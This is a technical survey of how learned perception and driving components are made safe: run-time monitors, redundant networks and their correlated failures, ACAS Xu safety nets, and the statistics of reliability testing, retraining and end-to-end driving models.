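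A model can also be right about an unfamiliar input. For example, SMIRK's filter rejected a simulated construction worker whom the detector had usually found. A model can also fail on an image that closely resembles its training data, and Fenn and colleagues note that monitors for such failures are difficult even to specify. Many out-of-distribution detectors are themselves learned models, so they need the same kind of evidence as the model they protect.

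A classifier can abstain without a separate detector by answering only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Designers can set the threshold by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of handing over to a person. If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm, the classifier should abstain whenever its probability of error is above 1 percent. This requires calibrated confidence, and it does not help when an object detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

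### Redundant channels and what voting can do

Copies of one network make the same mistakes, so redundant channels have to differ. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes two ways to make them differ. The channels can use different kinds of input, such as camera and radar, or do the same job with different models, training data and development teams.

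Designers must also choose a voting rule. The table is for three hypothetical detectors whose errors are all independent. Each detector misses 10 percent of objects and has a 1 percent chance of reporting an object where there is none.

| The system reports an object if | Missed objects | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| any detector reports it | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| at least two report it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
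| all three report it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

No rule is best for both kinds of error, so designers have to choose one based on the hazard analysis. If all three detectors miss the same 2 percent of objects, for instance because of fog, no rule can reduce the miss rate below 2 percent.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested whether they do. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI.

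Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate, and every program passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, however, the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometric calculations, caused most of these joint failures.

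Eckhardt and Lee explained why separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, then, averaged over all inputs:

P(two programs both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose θ is 0.5 for one input in 1,000 and 0.0005 for the rest. Its average is 0.001, so if failures were independent, the joint failure probability would be 10⁻⁶. The formula gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 250 times as high, even though the programmers worked separately.

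Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification.

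Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three programs, 11,844 had no failures. The published figures imply an average of about 416 failures for the other 5,452, slightly more than for a single program. Because the benefit of voting varied so much between combinations, engineers have to measure joint failures for the combination they intend to use.

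### Shared errors between neural networks

Neural networks can also fail together, because developers often train them on the same data and the same images are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that, across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Better models may therefore gain less from checking each other. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites research on language models in which the benefit of majority voting levels off and polling several answers can reinforce a shared misconception. This evidence makes independent errors a poor default assumption, although it does not give a correlation that engineers could apply to two camera networks.

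For object detectors, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures of the overlap:

- Coverage = 1 − average share of objects that every detector gets wrong
- Certainty = 1 − average share of objects that at least one detector gets wrong

Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of the combined system lies between these two values, whatever the voting rule. High certainty is not always good, because it can mean that the detectors are so alike that the second adds little.

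Nagao and Machida tested the measures on simulated driving data with different models and cameras. Developers can use the measures to compare combinations of detectors before choosing a voting rule, but coverage shows only what a rule would achieve if it always picked the right detector. Coverage also counts every object equally, so to support a claim about collisions it would have to be restricted to dangerous misses, as in ISCaP's risk-aware metrics.

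### When the model may have a lower assurance level

Aviation guidelines allow designers to develop a complex function less rigorously if a simpler part protects against its failures. With a monitor and backup at level A, the complex function can be at level C. For a learned function under run-time assurance, Fenn and colleagues list three conditions:

- The model is at level C or higher, and designers have not already used another part of the architecture to justify a reduction.
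- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the model under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the model can cause the monitor to fail.

Engineers can meet the last condition by isolating the two, for example on separate processors. Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether a learned function can meet the other two conditions. The second condition is especially hard to meet for perception, because a monitor that recognised every missed pedestrian would itself be an excellent pedestrian detector.

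The standards for industry and cars take a similar approach. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, designers can treat the model as not safety-related if the monitor takes over the full SIL or ASIL and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for and remove any common cause that could disable both, and any way that a failure of one could disable the other. Morikawa and Matsubara also suggest that a wrong output from three or more redundant models might count as a "safe fault", which needs no further protection. The car standard uses this idea for hardware faults that occur independently. Given Knight and Leveson's result, designers would need strong evidence before extending it to models.

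Two networks developed by separate teams may meet the rules on independence and still make correlated errors, such as both missing the same sign in low sun.

### Two networks for runway signs

The runway-sign system follows a plan that Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel proposed in 2022. *Runway Sign Classifier* describes the finished version, which warns the crew or brakes in dangerous situations and therefore needs level C. Two networks at level D process each image, and a monitor compares their results. If both networks detect the same type of sign in roughly the same place, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

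The designers tried to make the networks different in every respect. One is YOLOv2, built in MATLAB and trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear. The other is Faster R-CNN, written in Python and trained on images from the simulator X-Plane. Different people developed them, and the requirements also include different electronics and separate testers.

Both datasets nevertheless follow the same list of requirements, which names three American airports and four kinds of weather. Anything missing from this list, such as a faded sign, could be missing from both datasets. Ambiguities in a shared specification similarly caused joint failures among the AI-written programs.

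The overlap of the two boxes must be at least 32 percent of their combined area. The designers chose this threshold to limit rejections and keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time. They did not derive it from a hazard. Two boxes of equal size pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width. This may be harmless for a warning, since the type of sign matters more than its exact position.

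Availability is also a poor guide to safety here. Suppose each network misses a sign in 10 percent of images. If the misses are independent, both networks find the sign in 81 percent of images, only one finds it in 18 percent, and both miss it in 1 percent. The monitor can flag the 18 percent because the networks disagree, but it cannot flag the 1 percent. If the networks always miss the same images, they never disagree, so availability looks perfect even though both miss the sign in 10 percent of images. The important figure is how often both networks are wrong together, which *Runway Sign Classifier* does not report.

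The designers examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the models rather than the final code. They used the architecture to justify the other five, including traceability and test coverage of the network's requirements. This justification depends entirely on the networks failing differently.

### Neural networks and tables in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It looks up the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft in large tables, which score five horizontal advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables need about 4 GB of memory, too much for typical avionics. Neural networks trained to imitate the tables need far less memory but sometimes give a different advisory.

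Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined the network with the original table. They divided the possible situations into small boxes and used verification software to try to prove, for each box, that the network could give only advisories that the table also gives there. Where the proof failed, they kept the table entries as a "safety net". In flight, the system determines which box the current situation falls in, then uses the table entries if they were kept for that box and the network if they were not.

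*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety net that covers one simplified case, with fixed speeds and 304,000 boxes. The paper reports that the two best networks agreed with the table about 95 and 96 percent of the time.

Such averages can hide poor agreement in the situations where the table orders a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) tested five widely used ACAS Xu networks from earlier research. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of situations where it advises no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it orders one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed networks of this kind in a closed loop and found the compression unsafe.

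The safety net removes these disagreements because the correct answer is known for every situation and the inputs are only a few numbers. A camera-based detector has neither advantage, so designers cannot list in advance which images it will fail on.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The networks gave the right advisory for 99.65 and 97.77 percent of table entries, and stored entries corrected the rest. Christensen and colleagues checked only the table's grid points, so the system rounds each real situation to the nearest point. Damour and colleagues' proofs also covered the space between the points.

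The complete systems need 4.8 and 223 MiB, which Christensen and colleagues compare with at least 4 GiB for the full tables. But the simplified versions have only about 2 million and 36 million grid points, so plain tables that store each point's advisory in one byte would take about 2 and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the larger table to about 20 MiB.

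Boniol and colleagues store the table's advisories as binary decision diagrams, which merge identical parts of a decision tree, instead of using networks. Each 944 MB table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and every advisory stays the same. The diagrams do not keep the scores that the system needs when several aircraft approach at once, so they handle only one intruder. Boniol and colleagues also found that four of ten expected safety properties do not hold in at least one of the original tables, so a safety net that guarantees agreement with the table may still reproduce the table's errors.

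Fenn and colleagues conclude that this architecture does not justify a lower assurance level for the networks. In most situations only the network gives the answer, and no other part checks it. They regard the design as a way to save memory and power rather than to improve safety.

### When the safe response is itself dangerous

Every rejected output has a cost, because the system has to do something else instead. If each undetected error leads to harm, the total risk is:

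P(harm) = P(undetected error) + P(takeover) × P(harm | takeover)

Suppose undetected errors have a probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand, the monitor stops the vehicle in one demand out of 100, mostly because of false alarms, and one stop in 1,000 causes harm. Stopping adds 10⁻⁵, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. A stricter monitor might reduce undetected errors to 10⁻⁶ but stop the vehicle in one demand out of 20. The total would rise to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, making the system about two and a half times as dangerous.

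The harm from a takeover depends on the situation. An aircraft taxiing slowly can usually stop, but one in flight cannot. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one robotaxi dragged a pedestrian by pulling over when it should not have. Designers therefore need a range of responses, such as slowing down or leaving a larger gap, and evidence that each is safe in the situations where the system would use it.

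Lost availability also affects how good the backup must be. A backup that runs for a few seconds a year can be crude, but if the monitor rejects 5 percent of outputs, the backup runs 5 percent of the time and must be better. People may also start to ignore a system that often reports "don't know". Reliability figures can hide lost availability. Nagao and Machida define reliability as the probability that a system does not output errors, so a system that discarded every output would count as perfectly reliable.

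### Tying uncertainty to the causes of a hazard

A fixed confidence threshold does not reflect why an error would be dangerous. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) connects a model's uncertainty with the hazard analysis. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

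The method begins with the hazard that the car fails to detect someone and uses a fault tree to trace it back to conditions such as fog, darkness or a wet road. It then turns the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which a table gives the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. Other parts of the network represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thorough the tests were and how uncertain the detector is. The method estimates the detector's uncertainty from repeated runs, as Aich and colleagues do. During operation, the car feeds the conditions it measures into the network, which calculates a new confidence score.

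Suppose the detector has a 0.98 probability of working properly in clear air and 0.70 in dense fog, and that dense fog is present 5 percent of the time. Without a fog measurement, the probability that the detector is working properly is 0.966. If a sensor detects dense fog, that probability falls to 0.70, even if the detector's own confidence stays high. The car could then slow down before the detector makes a mistake.

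The method cannot account for conditions that the hazard analysis missed, because only conditions in the fault tree can lower the score. It also depends on trustworthy measurements of fog and light, and on initial probabilities, many of which come from experts. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance suggest refining the limits of the ODD with rules learned from simulation. One of their published rules, for fast driving in heavy rain, places the car inside its ODD only when the fog value is below about 2,600. Elsewhere they measure fog as visibility in metres, so the rule would permit driving in thick fog and forbid it in clearer air. Engineers would have to review such rules before a car used them.

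Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance present a proof of concept and do not measure whether the score prevents collisions. To use the score in a safety case, designers would have to choose the threshold at which the car slows or stops, then test how many dangerous errors occur above it.

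## How much testing can establish about a learned component

Fault trees, risk budgets and calculations about monitors all require a failure rate for the learned component. When that rate must be low, the best evidence developers can hope for is a long test with no failures. How low a rate such a test can support depends on the number of independent trials.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. For Pai's runway-sign component, a demand is one approach to a sign. The probability of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

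(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a component completes n trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/n, because a component with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of doing so. Showing that a component meets Pai's objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000, therefore takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

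These are whole approaches, whereas the 26,393 samples in Pai's recall test are images. A test of 15,000 images would cover only 1,250 approaches and support a limit of 2.4 × 10⁻³, twelve times the objective. Approaches to the same few signs at one airport also provide less information than approaches to different signs.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good components. The table shows the effect of allowing one or two failures for a component that misses one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the objective allows.

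| Missed signs allowed | Approaches needed | Chance that the good component passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. If they extend the test each time the component fails, the 95 percent no longer applies.

### Why 10⁻⁹ per hour is beyond testing

Showing by testing that a component meets the limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, takes about three billion flight hours without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 1,000 aircraft would have to do so for 342 years.

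Two papers from 1993 argue that better statistics cannot close this gap. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Faster testing helps if a system makes few decisions. By one calculation, testers who can check ten inputs per second need only 1.3 years to test a system that receives one input a day. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so its tests would have to run far faster than real time. Developers can replay recorded images to a neural network at high speed, but someone still has to record enough independent encounters and establish the correct answer for each.

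Extrapolating from past improvement doesn't help either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded bug removals. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 removals, but the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which combines test results with a prior belief. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours without a failure:

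P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without one is one half. An observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before expecting even odds of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap left by testing. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. After ten successes, the chance that the next project fails is still one in twelve. A formal proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may differ from reality. They nevertheless defended the 10⁻⁹ requirement as reasonable. They estimated that it means a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

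According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The sample-size argument does not depend on how the software was made, so it applies equally to neural networks.

### Counting evidence from before the test

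An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution over possible failure rates, which assessors can seldom justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. The method then uses the prior distribution that fits this belief and gives the least support to the reliability claim.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the method to a monitor that can overrule a car's planned movement. After n decisions without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most b is at least:

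a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Here a is the prior confidence that the component meets the stricter limit ε. In the worst case, a good component is exactly at ε, the worst value that still counts as good, and a bad one is just above b, where it is hardest to recognise as bad.

For the runway signs, b is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the formula gives these test lengths for 95 percent confidence:

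| Prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴ | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 75% | 18,500 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

A prior confidence of 90 percent halves the 15,000 approaches that the zero-failure rule requires, whereas 50 percent nearly doubles them. At 95 percent, the claim needs no testing and depends entirely on the assessor's earlier judgement. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, 90 percent prior confidence in 10⁻¹⁰ would still leave 830 million hours of testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, likewise conclude that other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs.

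Such beliefs are harder to justify for a learned component. With conventional software, assessors can sometimes argue that a program may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues consider this implausible for machine learning because failures are too easy to find. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes operational testing more important. Learned components therefore tend to have the least prior evidence, although they most need it to be strong.

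### What a single failure does to the claim

A learned component will probably fail at some point in a long test, and how that failure affects the claim depends on what the log records. The monitor that Salako and Muhammad consider can intervene unnecessarily or miss a danger. In their example, the monitor fails once just after an assessor has reached 95 percent confidence.

If the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred, but the prior evidence limits only the total failure rate, then in the worst case no number of further successes restores the lost confidence. The prior evidence is compatible with the belief that a good monitor never makes this kind of mistake, and under that belief a single instance proves that the monitor is not good.

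Confidence in the monitor can recover if there is evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of mistake. After about 9 × 10¹¹ successes and one failure, restoring confidence would take about 10¹³ more successes. An analysis that ignores the kind of failure requires only about a thousandth as many, so an assessor with a less detailed log can be far too optimistic even when trying to be cautious. These worst-case results reflect the limits of the evidence rather than a fault in the monitor. Developers can respond by logging the kind of each failure and collecting prior evidence for each kind separately.

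The formula also assumes independent outcomes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the probability that one failure immediately follows another as a separate unknown. When Salako and Muhammad allow for doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence first rises with the length of a failure-free run and later falls towards zero. A component that fails in clusters can go for long periods without failing, for example while the weather stays good, so a very long failure-free run may reflect the weather more than the component's reliability.

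### Whether redundancy makes testing easier

Designers can also try to build a very reliable system from components with testable failure rates. Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on the components failing independently. For example, a system might run three programs once per second and follow the majority, with each program failing in one execution out of a million. If the programs fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

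Measuring how often components fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. In the earlier monitor example, the model was wrong once in 1,000 demands and the monitor missed 1 percent of its errors. To confirm the 1 percent miss rate by the zero-failure rule, the monitor has to catch 300 errors out of 300. The model needs about 300,000 demands to produce that many errors, and a direct test of the combined rate of 10⁻⁵ would need the same number. Developers save time only if they can collect the model's errors faster, for instance by seeking out difficult scenes, and can show that these errors resemble those in normal use.

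### Weighting small regions of the input space

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in use, the p(x) in Pai's formula, the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the profile separately from the model's errors. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate:

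λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the model's error rate in that cell. If 90 percent of inputs fall in a cell with an error rate of 0.001 and 10 percent in one with a rate of 0.05, λ is 0.0059. The unweighted average of the two error rates would be 0.0255.

CUBICS also weights error rates by use, but for broad situations such as rainy nights. The cells of Dong and colleagues are so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. The method has four steps:

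1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate the operational profile by spreading each collected data point over its neighbourhood, a technique called kernel density estimation.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the model's errors. If the cell contains labelled data, their label is the right answer. If it is empty, the model's most frequent answer counts as right. A cell with conflicting labels counts as entirely wrong.
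4. Add up the weighted error rates and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

Dong and colleagues tried this on three artificial datasets in which each input consists of two numbers. One of the datasets came from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility.

| Dataset | Cells | Error on test data | Unweighted average over cells | Weighted by use | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
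| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens data, weighting raised the estimate by nearly two thirds, because the model's errors were near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were most common.

The upper bounds look too tight. If the test data follow the operational profile, the test error estimates the same quantity as λ, yet in the Siemens data the test error is almost four times the upper bound. Dong and colleagues take the lower cell figures as a sign that the model is robust. The treatment of empty cells probably contributes to the gap as well. If the model gets an entire empty cell wrong, the method treats the model's answer as correct and counts no errors there. The bound does not cover this possibility, so an assessor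 should explain the gap before relying on the lower figure.

### Where the cells run out

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 250 divisions per input, two inputs give 62,500 cells and three give 15.6 million. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 inputs, so the number of cells would have about 471,000 digits.

For images, Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to a few numbers (eight in their underwater study) and estimate the profile from those. They then test a random selection of small regions around images they have already collected. The resulting uncertainty accounts only for the choice of regions, not for errors in estimating the profile or each region's error rate. The estimate also leaves out scenes unlike any collected image.

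Dong and colleagues applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, such as pipes and gas tanks, and to a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. For each, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Adversarial training lowered the underwater detector's mean average precision, a common accuracy score, from 0.92 to 0.85 but reduced its estimated failure rate. For the ground robot, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall.

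The underwater study also lacked a target. Dong and colleagues suggest requiring the vehicle to match human divers or remote operators, but expect to find little data on how often those people fail. Their estimate covers only object classification, so a safety case would need separate evidence about position, timing and tracking.

### When the surroundings change

Every estimate so far applies to one version of a component in one environment. The National Academies committee notes that learning theory has traditionally assumed a fixed distribution of inputs and does not hold when the distribution changes. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant software updates or changes in the environment.

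In the earlier low-sun example, one approach in 1,000 was hard, and the component missed 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ of all signs. At an airport where one approach in 100 is hard, it would miss about 9 × 10⁻³. If engineers have separate failure rates for hard and ordinary approaches, they can calculate the new total without another test. CUBICS supports this kind of update with data from operation. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile from incoming data and adding a detector for sudden changes. Neither method helps if the failure rates themselves change.

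To check those rates in operation, engineers need to know the right answers. Salako and Muhammad describe how to obtain them for the car's safety monitor. If the monitor allows a movement, the next few seconds usually show whether the movement was safe. If it intervenes, a safe outcome does not prove that the intervention was necessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, and they can trust the resulting answer only as far as they trust the simulation.

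### When developers retrain the model

Retraining that fixes one error can introduce others anywhere in the input space. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to ordinary software. A bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, so confidence in the new version has to come largely from its own failure-free operation.

Developers can use recorded data for part of this testing. If they replay the same 15,000 approaches through the new model with no misses, the result supports the same limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This works only if they have not used the recordings for training or to choose between versions. If ten versions each have a failure rate exactly at the limit and fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. Replay is an open-loop test, so the new model still needs closed-loop tests.

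Comparing two versions of a model takes fewer labels than measuring a failure rate. Suppose the old and new models process 100,000 new approaches and disagree about 50 signs. People need to check only those 50. If the old model missed 35 of them and the new one missed 15, the new model missed 20 fewer signs in total, however many both missed. The old model's failure rate still has to come from earlier tests. The 15 new misses also deserve a closer look, since they could all be at one dangerous junction.

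Assessors can count some of the old version's safe operation as prior evidence for the new one. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that does this when there is good reason to believe the change was an improvement. They also cite a method by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini for introducing a system in stages, in which each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat longer one. Modest steps are possible because, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has a 99 percent chance of running another 100 hours without one, even with no prior evidence.

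### Carrying doubt about the evidence upward

A failure rate from a test is valid only if the test's assumptions hold, and some of them may be doubtful. Subjective logic, which Herd, Zacchi and Burton used for their motorway sign detector, separates missing evidence from evidence of failure. It represents an opinion about a claim as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After n trials with r successes and s failures, belief is r/(n + 2), disbelief is s/(n + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), which is the uncertainty that CUBICS reports.

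To obtain a single expected probability, engineers multiply the uncertainty by the base rate, usually 0.5 when nothing else is known, and add the result to the belief.

Suppose the runway-sign component finds the sign in all of 15,000 test approaches. The belief that it will find the next one is 0.99987, and the uncertainty is 0.00013. All these tests used a clean camera. Engineers judge that the camera will be clean in 99 percent of approaches, and they have no evidence about the rest, for which the uncertainty is therefore 1. In the simplest case, with the 99 percent taken as exact, the combined opinion is a weighted average:

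- belief = 0.99 × 0.99987 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 0.9899
- uncertainty = 0.99 × 0.00013 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

With a base rate of 0.5, the expected failure probability is about 0.005, 25 times the objective. Another 15,000 approaches with a clean camera would hardly change it. If the component instead found the sign in 300 approaches with a dirty camera, the combined uncertainty would fall to about 0.0002 and the expected failure probability to 0.0001, half the objective.

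These numbers are not confidence limits. After n successes, the opinion allows a failure probability of at most about 2/n, but the zero-failure calculation gives only 86 percent confidence in that limit. The expected failure probability also depends on the base rate. Before the 300 extra tests, raising the base rate from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce it from 0.005 to 0.001 without any new evidence about dirty cameras.

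## End-to-end models and pretrained models from outside suppliers

Most methods for linking a learned component to system safety need an output with a measurable error rate, such as a list of detected objects, and some knowledge of the training data. Two newer designs may not provide these. In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands, so there may be no object list for which to measure a miss rate. With a pretrained model from an outside supplier, the company that builds it into a vehicle (the integrator) may not know which data the supplier used.

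### How four companies build their driving systems

Tesla's design is the closest to fully end-to-end. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk by the company's head of AI, describes a single network that receives camera video, the car's speed and its route, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. The network can also output objects, traffic lights or a 3D reconstruction of the scene, but Elluswamy calls these outputs "auxiliary" because only the commands control the car. A later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), adds that engineers can attach such outputs for training and detach them in the car. Tesla trains the same network on data from its humanoid robots.

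Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three connected networks. The first combines camera, laser and radar data into a list of objects and embeddings, which are learned numerical descriptions that people cannot read directly. The second is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. The third uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path. Waymo trains the three together, so a bad path leads to corrections in all of them. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov therefore regards "end-to-end" as a way of training that is compatible with separate modules, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

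*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model from NVIDIA, which supplies models to other companies. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it processes images and text and also outputs movements. One network first writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A second network then uses the first network's internal state to generate the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

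Wayve, a British company, trains one large network for the whole driving task. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Wayve's engineers can ask the car to explain its decisions. Wayve's diagram of the system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but *Understanding AI* could not find out how it works.

| System | From sensor data to a path | Readable outputs | Separate check on the path |
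|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network | Optional | None mentioned in Elluswamy's talks |
| Wayve | One network | Explanations in words | A "safety expert sub-system", not publicly explained |
| NVIDIA Alpamayo | A vision-language model and a path generator | A written reason for each path | Not part of the model |
| Waymo | Three networks trained together | Objects and road layout | A validation layer that is itself partly learned |

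### The case for removing interfaces

An object list contains only what its designers thought to include. Elluswamy shows one Tesla waiting for chickens to cross a road and another backing up and driving around geese that are standing still. The cue is how the birds move their legs, and a conventional system would need what Elluswamy calls "a chicken leg detector" to pass it on. Fixed rules create a similar problem. Driving around a puddle may mean entering the oncoming lane, and whether that is sensible depends on the traffic and how far ahead the car can see.

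The Tempe crash supports part of this argument, because a hand-written rule kept the pedestrian's earlier positions from reaching the path prediction. An end-to-end network has no such hand-written rule, but it could learn an equally harmful one, and investigators would find the learned rule much harder to identify.

Elluswamy's examples are clips that Tesla selected, so they do not show how often the system gets such scenes right. NVIDIA reported that, in difficult scenes, a small Alpamayo model that wrote out its reasons had an average path error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a version that output only paths. In ordinary scenes the error fell by less, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. These errors are for the best of six proposed paths, which the car would not necessarily choose. Both versions were end-to-end, so the results do not show how end-to-end models compare with modular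 systems.

NVIDIA then let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The car left the road in 11 percent of them with reasoning and 17 percent without. NVIDIA also reports a 25 percent reduction in close encounters, but the rate fell from 4 to 3 percent, or from three scenarios to about two. This difference of one percentage point is smaller than the stated margins of two to three points.

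*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public evidence for end-to-end driving systems still consists of benchmark scores, with few formal guarantees. Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single-network design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Dolgov has a competing product to defend, but his objection has substance, because engineers can test Waymo's object list separately, while a network without one has no equivalent output to test.

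### What an auxiliary output can show

In a conventional system, the planner gets information about pedestrians only through the object list, so the list's miss rate belongs in the fault tree. In an end-to-end system, the model may compute the list and the path from the same internal features, but the path does not have to depend on the list.

Suppose engineers test 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the auxiliary list includes the pedestrian in 9,990 of them. The planned path gives way in 9,900 of those encounters and in five of the other ten. The list's miss rate is 0.1 percent, but the planned path fails to give way in 95 encounters, or 0.95 percent, and the pedestrian was on the list in 90 of them.

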